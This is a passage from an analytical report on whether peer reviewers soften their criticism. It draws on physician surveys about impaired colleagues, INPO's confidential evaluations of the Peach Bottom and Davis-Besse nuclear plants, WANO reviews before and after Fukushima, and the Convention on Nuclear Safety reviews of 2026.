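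States can also refuse to take part. Lane (2026) describes several cases of non-cooperation and withdrawal that have broken the review's universal coverage. If reviewers fear that a harsh report will drive a state out, they have a reason other than friendship to be gentle, and it might be a good one if a mild review is better than none.

### Doctors and nurses who keep quiet

All these studies infer leniency from the pattern of reviews, but in medicine researchers have asked people directly whether they kept quiet about a colleague. DesRoches and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 US physicians for a study published in 2010. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, 17% of them knew of an impaired colleague, for example one with a drug problem, and almost a third of those had not reported the colleague to the relevant authorities. More than a third of all respondents did not agree that physicians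 should report impaired colleagues.

Their reasons match several terms of the earlier model. Some feared retribution, which is the expected loss from retaliation. Some thought nothing would happen, so they saw little benefit in reporting. Others assumed somebody else would do it, which is the free-rider problem. Some thought the punishment would be excessive, which has no counterpart in the model because it concerns harm to the colleague, not to the person reporting him. This reason may also be important in peer review. A reviewer who expects a plant's owners to overreact to a finding, perhaps by sacking a decent maintenance manager, could soften it out of fairness.

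*The opioid‐impaired provider* partly blames a "hidden curriculum", the attitudes trainees pick up from senior doctors, which may contradict what medical schools formally teach. This is close to cultural capture and would help explain why so many physicians rejected the duty to report rather than merely failing to carry it out.

These figures probably understate how often physicians kept quiet. A physician who protected a colleague may not want to admit it, even in a survey, and can hide it by denying that he knew. The survey then counts him neither among those who knew nor among those who kept quiet. For example, if 400 of 2,000 physicians knew of an impaired colleague and 170 of them said nothing, the true figures would be 20% and 42.5%. If 60 of those 170 denied having known, the survey would find that 17% knew and that 32% of those kept quiet. The survey also can't count physicians who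 worked beside an impaired colleague and never noticed.

The kind of problem also affects how hard it is to raise. Dutch nursing staff found it harder to accuse a colleague of misconduct than to criticise their work. In the national survey *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care*, 52% said it would be difficult or very difficult to report suspected drug or alcohol abuse by a colleague and 50% said the same of fraud, compared with 35% for substandard care and 20% for poor communication with patients.

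Doctors and nurses have to volunteer a report about a colleague they will see the next day, and it may end that colleague's career. A visiting plant reviewer has an official duty to criticise and goes home after two weeks, so he should find it easier to speak. The medical figures are therefore a poor guide to how often plant reviewers keep quiet, though they are better evidence of why people do.

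### Where closeness helped and where it hurt

| Field | Kind of closeness | Sign of leniency | Sign of better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant panels | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes, small | Yes, and worth slightly more than the leniency cost |
| Journal referees | Few steps apart in the co-author network | Yes, though distant referees may have been too harsh | Not measured |
| Factory inspections | Inspector had visited before | Fewer violations recorded, perhaps because inspectors missed some | None found, and familiar teams may have missed more |
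| Governments | Political alliance | Yes, in the choice of topics | Not measured, but targets accept allies' advice more often |
| Medicine | Working together | Yes, by physicians' own admission | Colleagues may see what outsiders can't, but the surveys did not test this |

Every row shows some sign of leniency, and the methods differ widely, so the accounting result is unlikely to be a fluke. Better detection is clear only for grant panels, but Li was also the only one of these researchers to measure quality independently of the reviewers. The gaps in the last column are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that inside knowledge improves detection.

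Li's theoretical model shows when a committee should follow a biased expert's advice. The committee wants to fund a project only if its expected quality is above some standard U. A reviewer who gets a private benefit B from seeing his own field funded will recommend the project if he expects its quality to be above U − B. The committee should still follow his advice if B is small enough, because he knows more than anyone else involved, but should ignore it if B is so large that his recommendation is no longer informative.

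The same reasoning can apply to a safety review. If a weakness belongs in the report when its seriousness is above T, a friendly reviewer will report it only when its seriousness is above T + B. The report then omits weaknesses between T and T + B but still includes the worst ones, so on this view friendly experts are well worth using.

That conclusion assumes B is the same for every weakness, but the evidence from governments and nurses suggests it varies. Allies avoided the issues that threatened a regime, and nurses found misconduct the hardest thing to report. If B grows with how embarrassing a finding is, a friendly reviewer will report a badly worn valve but may leave out a manager who hides bad news, even if the manager is the greater danger. Detecting this would require comparing the topics of peers' and outsiders' findings as well as the number of findings.

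## US nuclear operators reviewing one another: the record of INPO

INPO's evaluators have visited US nuclear plants since the early 1980s and report their findings to each utility's chief executive. They have had to criticise managers as well as equipment. Hardly any of their reports are public, but a few have come out through a scandal, a leak and freedom of information requests. These few are the best evidence of what nuclear operators write about one another when they expect the reports to stay private.

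### A design meant to produce frank reviews

The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded INPO in response. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes how INPO worked.

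An evaluation team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came for that one evaluation from utilities other than the one under review. The work took five or six weeks, two of them on site. INPO matched the industry's salaries to hire people who knew as much as those they evaluated.

INPO's permanent staff have no plant of their own that an offended utility could later review. Visiting peers are more exposed to retaliation, because only 26 utilities ran reactors in 2011. If each team has seven visitors from seven different utilities, the earlier model gives a 28% chance (7/25) that a utility they review will have someone on the next team to review a given visitor's utility. However, the visitors can leave the most awkward findings to INPO's staff.

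INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president showed the chief executives every site's grade in a private meeting, where any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain himself. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this got the top of the industry "focused on the poor performer". It also eased the free-rider problem, because executives who shared the risk of an accident now knew which colleague to press, and they sometimes offered to lend him staff.

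Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the utilities, also charged lower premiums for plants with top INPO grades. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC can fine a utility or shut its plant.

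These arrangements gave utilities good reasons to fix what INPO found, but they also made a bad grade more damaging, which gave evaluators a reason to avoid giving one. Chief executives made up most of the board that approved INPO's budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked whether an organisation funded by the industry could judge it impartially. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a grade of 1, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Either better plants or gentler grading would produce these figures. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, which suggests that the plants improved, though this drop can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

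The commission wanted the oil industry to set up a similar body but thought the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, unfit to run it. The association lobbied for oil companies, had often opposed stricter safety rules and worked by consensus. An organisation that publicly defends its members' safety has a reason not to document their failings. The commission also expected problems with trade secrets and competition law, and noted that drilling companies and their technology were much more varied than nuclear plants.

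### Rees's case for peer pressure

Rees argued in 1994 that self-regulation had transformed US nuclear safety, to the surprise of people who expected an industry to protect its own members. He called the system "communitarian regulation" and said the utilities had developed a shared industrial morality and enforced it through communal pressure. Officials told him that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". According to a passage quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*, the utilities united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

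His book includes industry-wide safety indicators as well as officials' accounts. The indicators can show that plants became safer, but they can't separate INPO's influence from that of the regulator, which also became stricter after the accident. The accounts are more informative about peer pressure, but they come from insiders. INPO's reports were confidential and its meetings closed, so anyone studying how executives pressed one another depended on the industry for much of the evidence. Peer pressure could also improve plants even if the written reports were too lenient, provided that executives knew which plants were in trouble. Finding out whether evaluators softened their criticism therefore requires access to the reports themselves.

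### Peach Bottom: what INPO told a failing utility

In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, who later chaired WANO, sent a 12-page letter to a director of the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The utility's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988) with attachments that included earlier letters, ratings and pages of evaluators' field notes. The letter and attachments show what INPO had been telling the company for three years.

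In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found declining performance. At the exit meeting in January, they handed the chief executive, James Everett, a separate paper. In it they described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to correct people who fell short, and wrote that plant managers expected headquarters to undermine them if they tried to enforce high standards. INPO explained that it did not put such "subjective comments" in its evaluation reports.

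Leaving a weakness out of the report fits the definition of a softened finding, though INPO described it plainly to Everett, the person best placed to act. Anyone who read only the report would have had a milder impression of the plant. That probably included the insurer, which had arranged two months earlier to receive a copy of each evaluation report.

INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and recorded more than 430 deficiencies, about a third of which concerned how people did their jobs. It gave the plant a 5, a grade it had given to only three of the other 44 plants it evaluated in the past year. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". At the exit meeting, the plant's managers successfully disputed four or five details, and the discussion then focused on those. A week later Pate wrote again, complaining that the managers were using their knowledge to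 defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread them and that they had only been trying to help INPO improve its inspections.

These letters are good evidence that peers can be severe. Pate wrote them privately to the head of a member company, more than a year before the scandal that made Peach Bottom notorious. The NRC's assessment of the plant for April 1985 to January 1986 made much the same criticisms, that managers were defensive and did not hold people accountable. INPO had raised them with the company five months before the NRC issued its report.

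However, INPO called its lowest category "marginal", a mild word for a plant it thought had a reduced margin of safety. The grade also had less immediate effect than later descriptions suggest. *Changing Business as Usual* says that a 5, the lowest grade, triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept its permission to operate for almost 15 months after receiving one.

An INPO team visiting a nuclear plant in April 1986 watched a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, making his legs buckle. The supervisors who saw it didn't reprimand the adviser. A month earlier, operators at the plant had moved control rods incorrectly. INPO had warned the industry about such errors, but the plant's operations engineer had removed one of INPO's reports on them from the operators' required reading. In June the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for violations resulting from operators'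 mistakes.

INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade to 4 after an evaluation in October 1986. It had seen progress in several areas, but the number of long-standing issues had fallen only from 25 to 23. In the paper it gave the company, INPO still said that the plant compared unfavourably with the rest of the industry. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

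*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's inspectors with reporting the sleeping operators and says their concerns prompted the order. Pate had every reason to claim the credit, but his letter gives a different account. In late 1986 the company assigned six General Electric engineers to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. After complaining to management without success, the engineers told the NRC. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, also traces the order to information that reached the NRC in March 1987. In the first stage of their inquiry, investigators had confirmed that operators slept, played video games and sometimes left the control room unattended.

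INPO's field notes from 1985 mention some operators reading unauthorised material, but the evaluators did not report anyone asleep. Crews probably stayed awake while the evaluators were watching, whereas the engineers worked beside the crews for months. A shared blind spot is a less likely explanation, because no reactor operator thinks sleeping on duty is normal. An unannounced night visit would probably have helped more with this kind of problem than a stricter evaluator or one from another industry.

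After the shutdown, the company asked INPO for a panel of experienced nuclear managers to advise on its recovery. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the fundamental problem was at headquarters and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The next month Austin, then chief operating officer, told Pate that an outside consultancy had found that the problems were unique to the plant. A day later the consultancy's president called Pate to say the opposite, and that the company's leaders had known this for weeks.

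INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. When its team presented the findings from its visits in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December, after strong resistance, the company let INPO read its internal interviews about the sleeping. At least one interviewee said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

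In the January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. INPO asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an advocacy group. The NRC later wrote that the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other organisations. By March 1989, as the plant prepared to restart, the company had replaced managers from shift level up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders.

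The company responded to INPO's criticism with improvement programmes in 1985 and 1986, and put the manager of its better-rated plant in charge of both. But Austin conceded that they had failed to change attitudes at Peach Bottom. INPO had criticised the plant candidly in private for more than two years without solving the problem, and Pate's chronology lists no warning from INPO to the NRC before the shutdown. INPO took its most forceful steps, such as going to the board and asking the company to circulate INPO's criticism, after the NRC had acted.

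Peach Bottom was also one of the worst plants in the country, so Pate's bluntness is weak evidence of how evaluators treated a plant that might have deserved either a 2 or a 3. The rating experiments suggest that softening is more likely in such borderline cases.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

While the utilities were getting used to INPO's criticism, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, tried to make some of INPO's work public. It asked for reports that INPO had given to the NRC about events at nuclear plants. These were warnings sent to all utilities after a mishap, not evaluations of individual plants, but the argument over releasing them was much the same.

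According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, INPO officials shared Kovynev's view that publicity would make people at the plants less open. They also said that utilities would become defensive and try to satisfy legal requirements instead of aiming for excellence, and that INPO would come to look like a regulator. In March 1990 a federal district court ruled that the NRC could withhold the event reports, accepting that the agency would work less effectively if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality. An appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release them in 1992, ruling that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is exempt from disclosure if the provider would not normally make it public.

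INPO's argument is plausible, and Pate might well have written more carefully if he had expected journalists to read his letters to Everett. But Peach Bottom's managers were defensive even in private. The leadership also changed soon after INPO's criticism began to circulate more widely, though the plant had been shut for ten months by then, so the letter was not the only pressure on them. The courts decided only whether the law allowed the NRC to withhold the documents, and didn't have to decide whether secrecy made evaluators more honest.

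Outsiders can't check INPO's reports any more than they can check WANO's. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites Lochbaum and colleagues, who object that the public can't tell how serious a plant's problems are or whether the plant has dealt with them. The council suggested that managers publish summaries.

From August 1990, NRC procedures required the inspectors stationed at each plant to read INPO's evaluation and compare it with the NRC's own results. However, the inspectors were not allowed to keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. NRC staff told GAO that they might use one in "rare instances", but couldn't name any.

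INPO's evaluations also led the NRC to cut back its own inspections of plant management, which left fewer chances to detect softened criticism. In the early 1980s the NRC sent special teams to examine how plants were managed and to judge INPO's effectiveness. They inspected ten plants in 1981. The following year the NRC cut this to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which the NRC staff involved thought were more comprehensive than their own.

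GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already told the utilities. As a result, the public might not have learned of these problems. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

### What the leaked reports contained

In December 1993 Public Citizen published a comparison of confidential INPO evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. According to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, the group had 56 INPO reports and would not say how it got them.

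The Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reports that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO identified. INPO listed 35 problems with the training and qualification of operators, and the NRC addressed 13. Peer reviewers who suppressed most of what they saw would be unlikely to report so many problems that the regulator did not.

But the two kinds of document differed, as accountants' peer reviews and PCAOB reports do. An INPO report listed the results of a single two-week visit, measured against standards of excellence. The NRC's assessment summarised 12 to 24 months of its own inspections, with a few examples, and judged whether the plant was safe. Public Citizen had also checked whether INPO's findings appeared in the NRC's assessments, which can reveal what the regulator left out. Checking for omissions by the peer reviewers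 would require starting with the NRC's findings.

The NRC (1994) made a more detailed comparison for one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, after a senator asked about it. INPO's report from January 1993 contained five findings:

| INPO's finding at Davis-Besse | What the NRC had recorded |
|---|---|
| Weak teamwork and communication when operators dealt with simulated emergencies | Similar weaknesses in inspection reports, but not in its overall assessment |
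| Missing and late reports to INPO's database of equipment failures | Nothing; this was INPO's requirement, not the NRC's |
| No reliable check on the accuracy of workers' radiation measurements | Nothing specific; it later judged the possible errors minor |
| Many radiation technicians unaware of lessons from past overexposures | Mixed performance by technicians, but generally good |
| Too little testing of radiation workers' practical skills | Some poor performance, which it had not traced to training |

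The NRC concluded that the two organisations broadly agreed about the plant. It also admitted that a supervisor who should have read INPO's report had not done so, although an inspector at the plant had.

INPO's executive summary is more relevant to softening than anything in the table, because it listed only strengths and mentioned none of the five findings. The NRC took this to mean that INPO had not thought the findings very significant. That may be right, but a director who read only the summary would have learned of no weaknesses. A summary like this would also be a poor basis for the public summaries that the National Research Council later proposed.

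At least one of INPO's findings deserved attention. In April 1993, three months after the report, staff at Davis-Besse accidentally sent about 13,570 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system to a storage tank. The NRC investigated that month's events and found weaknesses that included poor communication.

The comparison is less reassuring when it starts from the NRC's findings. The NRC attributed most of the plant's mishaps over 18 months to failures to follow procedures, inattention to detail and misoperated equipment, and none of INPO's five findings was about these problems. INPO's evaluators may have softened their criticism, or they may have seen little of this in two weeks. Some of the mishaps also happened after they had left. Their observation notes could help settle which explanation is right.

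Even a complete set of leaked reports would leave out some of INPO's criticism, because INPO gave some of it to executives separately. At Peach Bottom, its spoken and private criticism was harsher than its formal report. If INPO gave Davis-Besse's chief executive a similar private paper, Public Citizen's comparison made INPO look gentler than it was. For outsiders who had only the report, the effect would have been the same as if INPO had softened its criticism.

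Researchers could extend the comparison without another leak, because the NRC (2020) has put several INPO evaluations from the early 1980s in its public library, including those of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants. They could list the weaknesses in NRC inspection reports from the same months and check which ones INPO also recorded. Because the evaluations are so old, researchers would learn more about INPO's early years than about its present habits.

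### The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor

Davis-Besse later had what GAO called the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. In March 2002 its staff discovered that acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water leaking through cracked tubes in the lid had evaporated and left behind boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reactor. The hole was about four by five inches and six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had reached the stainless steel liner, the last layer of metal holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

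NRC investigators found that signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. Staff had not properly removed the acid deposits and had failed to recognise the damage. INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so it had probably evaluated this one twice between then and the discovery. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell from the public investigations whether it had marked the plant down, and the 1993 report is too old to help.

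The problem was probably within the scope of INPO's evaluations, which covered maintenance, engineering, and how well a plant corrected its problems and learned from events elsewhere. Evaluators may not have been able to get to the lid while the reactor was running, but they could have asked how the plant inspected it and what staff did about the deposits.

NRC inspectors didn't expect Davis-Besse's staff to inspect them in return, but they also missed the danger at the plant, which points towards a blind spot shared by the regulator and the industry. In working notes from July 2002, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting*, NRC investigators recorded that the responsible regional office had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and had left two and a half years between inspections of how the plant corrected its problems. By August, the NRC task force had concluded that both the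 agency and the industry had failed to assess earlier experience with cracked tubes and acid corrosion.

So reciprocity isn't needed to explain what went wrong, though INPO may still have softened its criticism. An evaluator could have noticed the deposits and accepted the plant's assurance that they were harmless, or written them down and lost the argument at the team's evening meeting. INPO's field notes at Peach Bottom recorded details as small as a kick behind the knee. If its evaluators took similar notes at Davis-Besse between 1998 and 2002, those notes would show whether anyone recorded boric acid on the reactor lid.

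## Nuclear reviews across borders: WANO, the IAEA and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

INPO works in a single country, alongside a regulator that can shut a plant. No international regulator has that power, so a plant's managers may depend more on what foreign colleagues are willing to tell them. WANO's teams report in private. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, sends its own teams when a government asks, and many of their results become public. Some teams examine national regulators, while Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) examine plants. Governments also question one another every three years under a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

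### Diplomatic wording

The most direct evidence on wording is a remark in the 2003 study by Wahlström and colleagues that the results of IAEA reviews often become public one way or another, and that this often leads to "a quite diplomatic report". Like Kovynev, they expect confidential reviews to be more candid. Reviews that a utility commissions for itself can be more candid still, but they lack established procedures and are vulnerable to hidden agendas.

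WANO's team leaders also have the job of toning down harsh statements in their reports. Wahlström and colleagues advise reviewers to write neutrally, record facts instead of opinions and never criticise individuals, because people become defensive when they are criticised undiplomatically. This advice is sensible for findings about equipment, but it makes some findings about people hard to write. At Peach Bottom, INPO kept its frankest comments about managers out of the report.

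Polite wording does not always hide criticism from experienced readers. An OSART that visited the Tihange 3 reactor in Belgium in 2023 made five recommendations and nine suggestions. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026) lists, among the issues the plant later resolved, "enhancing" how it managed temporary modifications to limit their number and duration. An experienced manager would understand that the team had found too many makeshift changes left in place for too long, though a journalist might not. The wording softens such a finding only if the team thought the problem was worse than an experienced reader would gather.

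The remark about diplomatic reports is informed opinion. Wahlström and colleagues did not compare a public and a confidential report on the same plant or give an example of a diplomatic IAEA report. They relied on WANO's documents and staff, and the staff had a reason to believe in confidentiality because their organisation depends on it.

Public reports can be harsh. In the 1990s, a review of all the nuclear plants of Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, led to the long-term shutdown of several of them, and the full review was published online. The IAEA has also reported damaging findings. In February 2012, a maintenance error cut off outside power to the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea. One backup generator failed to start and the other was out of service, so the reactor had no cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager concealed this from the regulator and his head office. *Post-Fukushima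 WANO* (Felgate, 2012) cites an IAEA report on a staff survey that May, in which only 23.2% responded positively on whether safety was the overriding priority. Reviewers probably find it easier to publish a figure like that after a scandal than during a routine visit.

Publishing reviews may be worthwhile even if it makes them milder. Suppose confidential reviewers report 60% of a plant's weaknesses and the plant fixes half of those, or 30% of the total. If publication reduced the share reported to 45%, but public pressure raised the share of those fixed to 70%, the plant would fix 31.5% of the total. Nobody has measured either effect, so the example shows only that milder reports need not make plants less safe. Wahlström and colleagues accept that it may be necessary to publish a summary and keep the details confidential. They also warn that public reviews could create unhealthy competition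 between plants or between reviewing organisations. Plants that could choose their reviewers might reward leniency, as Gujarat's factories did.

### Late reviews, repeated findings and silent reactors

In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, spoke frankly about its problems at a summer school for nuclear professionals in Oxford. According to *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), WANO had by then reviewed every nuclear station in the world, but 21 stations had missed its goal of one review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. Reviewers were finding the same weaknesses on later visits. WANO also expected one report of a mishap or other event per reactor per year, but about 30 of the world's roughly 440 reactors were "silent", meaning their operators reported none.

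None of this directly shows that reviewers softened their criticism. The late reviews were a failure to visit plants on time, which is separate from how critical a team is when it does visit. They do suggest that WANO had trouble making its members keep their promises.

The repeated weaknesses mainly show poor follow-up. They even count slightly against softening, because a team that reports a weakness a second time is telling the plant's managers that their first response failed. But managers may have done too little because the first report made the problem sound minor. Wahlström and colleagues had heard about recurring observations eight years earlier, and suggested that the findings were too abstract to act on, that they reflected dilemmas with no good solution, or that staff were too busy. Polishing might make the findings more abstract. WANO's staff said they had no clear view of how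 best to deal with the problem.

WANO's members share event reports in confidence, which is supposed to encourage openness, but the operators of about 7% of reactors shared none. This is evidence about operators' candour, not reviewers'. Felgate doesn't give a reason for the missing reports, and the operators may have been embarrassed, short of staff or uninterested.

He also reported that 62% of the most important events in 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had. WANO's performance indicators had stopped improving over the previous five years, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed. More candid reports would not have helped much if plants were already failing to act on what they knew.

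### What peers had examined before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a member of WANO. WANO had reviewed every station by that August, so Fukushima Daiichi must have had at least one peer review. The report is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it mentioned flooding.

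The plant's tsunami defences were probably outside the scope of that review. WANO did not assess plant design, which includes the height of a sea wall and the position of a backup generator. In 2011 Felgate listed "some role" for WANO in examining design issues as a likely change after the accident.

It is less clear whether reviewers should have asked what staff would do after the power failed. Wahlström and colleagues listed emergency preparedness among ten areas that a full WANO review covered in 2003, but not in their shorter list of areas that every review included. After the accident, WANO planned to make it a core area and to add the management of severe accidents, in which the fuel is damaged. A team at Fukushima Daiichi might therefore have read the evacuation plan without asking how operators would cool three reactors without power. Felgate conceded that WANO had concentrated more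 on preventing accidents than on limiting their consequences.

Six days after the earthquake, WANO told its members to check whether they could cope with floods, earthquakes and a complete loss of power. It set a deadline of May 13 and received answers for every commercial reactor except those at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, so the exercise comes close to a second look at the whole industry. The most common gap in Felgate's tally, with 218 entries, was equipment that staff would need after an earthquake but that was not rated to survive one. Procedures that were missing, out of date or not yet in use had 203 entries, emergency equipment that was not stored properly had 151, and equipment that was unavailable or didn't work had 79.

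Peer reviewers had visited all these stations. The plants' own staff found the gaps in about eight weeks, so they can't have been very hard to see once somebody asked. The review teams probably did not look, because the subject was outside their scope or because they all regarded such gaps as normal. It is difficult to believe that teams all over the world noted these weaknesses and then left them out to be polite. The industry had had warnings, and Felgate's own list of them includes a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004 and an earthquake at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007.

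Operators themselves decided what WANO would review. An industry that sets the scope of its own reviews can keep a subject out of every report without any reviewer softening a finding. The operators may have had good reasons for their choice, since a visiting team can't check a reactor's design in two weeks. Even so, reviewers completely independent of TEPCO would have missed the sea wall if they had followed the same instructions.

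The Japanese regulator is a better example of possible softening. When an IAEA team reviewed it in 2007, it was part of the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. The team reported that it was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. The team also recommended clarifying how the regulator's role related to that of a second safety body. After the accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and in 2012 Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry. The 2007 reviewers had seen the awkward arrangement and described it gently, but they may have believed what they wrote. Regulators can be independent in practice even when they are not formally separate, and collusion is hard to detect in a short visit.

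Other governments could also have asked Japan about tsunamis under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the siting and design of plants as well as emergency preparedness. It is hard to tell from the public record whether any did. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), Japan put its 2005 national report on the IAEA's public website but not its 2008 report, and had not posted its answers to other countries' questions there since 2002.

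### WANO's reforms

In April 2011 WANO set up a commission to recommend changes to the organisation. All 14 people on the commission were current or former leaders of nuclear operators or industry organisations. WANO's board approved their recommendations that October, and WANO's members supported them unanimously at a meeting in Shenzhen, China.

Felgate presented the resulting list of 12 changes in 2012. WANO would extend its work to emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. It would review and grade each station every four years instead of reviewing it every six, and review the head office of every member within six years. It would also examine its own regional centres and decide when a review by another body, such as the IAEA or INPO, was equivalent to its own.

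The wider scope directly addresses what went wrong before Fukushima. Reviewing head offices also makes sense, because INPO found Peach Bottom's main problem there. Shorter intervals between reviews should help with weak follow-up.

The reforms did less about collegial capture. WANO did not plan to bring in reviewers from other industries or to ban return reviews, and more frequent reviews make a return review slightly more likely. In the earlier model, with a pool of 15 operators, the chance of one over twelve years is about 14% with reviews every six years and about 20% with reviews every four. Grades could reduce capture or worsen it. A poor grade is harder to overlook than a politely worded paragraph, but grading also gives WANO's reviewers the same motive for generosity that INPO's evaluators and the accounting firms' reviewers had.

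WANO was at least visiting often by 2026. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) lists a WANO review at all three Swedish nuclear sites between September 2023 and January 2026. The convention's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026) lists three reviews and two follow-up visits in the latest reporting period for Switzerland, which has three sites with working reactors. This fits the four-year schedule.

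Both documents give details of what IAEA teams found, but neither describes what WANO's teams found. Outsiders can see that WANO is reviewing more often, but without the findings they can't judge whether its reports have become more candid or whether plants fix more of the weaknesses. WANO presents its 2015 review of the Ohi plant in western Japan as an example of frank criticism. That review may well have been frank, but because WANO chose it, it is weak evidence about the average review.

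### Governments reviewing one another

Countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 in response to Chernobyl. By April 2026 it had 98 members, including many without a nuclear plant. Every three years, each member is supposed to submit a report on its nuclear safety and answer written questions from the others. It then presents the report in Vienna to a group of about 14 countries, which agrees on a short review. The treaty has no sanctions, so it depends almost entirely on what governments are willing to ask and admit.

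The members of a country group all review one another in the same week, which makes reciprocity more immediate than in most arrangements. In the earlier model, the chance of a return review is therefore 100%. The group, which includes the country under review, approves each review by consensus. Sweden, for example, was one of the 14 members of the group that approved the report on Sweden. A government could presumably block any sentence it found unacceptable.

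Most participants GAO surveyed for its 2010 report said peer review was at least somewhat effective at encouraging countries to describe and acknowledge problems in their national reports. Of 32 respondents, 13 called it very effective, 17 called it somewhat effective, and two didn't know.

GAO did the survey carefully. Only half of the 64 members it contacted responded, but they resembled the rest in region, nuclear programme and length of membership. GAO also promised not to identify anyone's answers. Not all the answers were favourable. When asked how effectively peer review encouraged enough technical detail to understand specific safety concerns, ten members chose very effective, ten somewhat effective and ten neither effective nor ineffective.

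The respondents' approval is still weak evidence that the reviews were candid. They both gave and received reviews, so they were partly rating themselves, and they would probably also have approved of a process that spared everyone embarrassment. The question also concerned what countries admitted in their own reports, not whether reviewers pressed them on what they left out. Half of the respondents complained that the lack of performance measures limited the treaty's usefulness. Without such measures, they could judge effectiveness by little more than their impressions of the meetings.

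Fukushima is another reason for caution. GAO reports that the respondents operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Japan had 54, more than the 33 reactors in countries that didn't respond, so it must have been among the respondents. The accident happened eleven months after GAO published its results in April 2010. This doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about the process in general, but they were confident in it while one of the largest nuclear programmes had a serious problem.

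About two-thirds of them also thought that the public probably or definitely should not be able to observe the meetings, and some told GAO that confidentiality had made national reports more comprehensive. But most wanted the public to have more access to the meetings' results. In one rather modest success that GAO describes, the United States agreed, after questions about its 2008 report, to discuss the costs and benefits of stricter radiation standards with state governments and plant operators.

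### What the 2026 reviews contained

Outsiders can now judge some of the results. The regulators of Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium have published the full reviews of their countries from the April 2026 meeting, although the pages are marked "Restricted". Other regulators have published summaries.

The reviews use four labels. A Suggestion is an action a country needs to take to better meet its obligations. A Challenge is a difficult task or a weakness that needs to be fixed, so it isn't necessarily a criticism. An Area of Good Performance is praise for something a country has done well, and a Good Practice is praise for something new that others could copy.

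| Country | Challenges | Suggestions | Good Practices | Areas of Good Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2 | 1 | None listed | 4 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Belgium | 2, one of them carried over | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 new, 2 carried over | Not mentioned | 2 | 6 |
| France | 2 "key issues" | Not mentioned | 1 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 5 | 4 |
| All countries | 164 | 57 | 22 | 207 |

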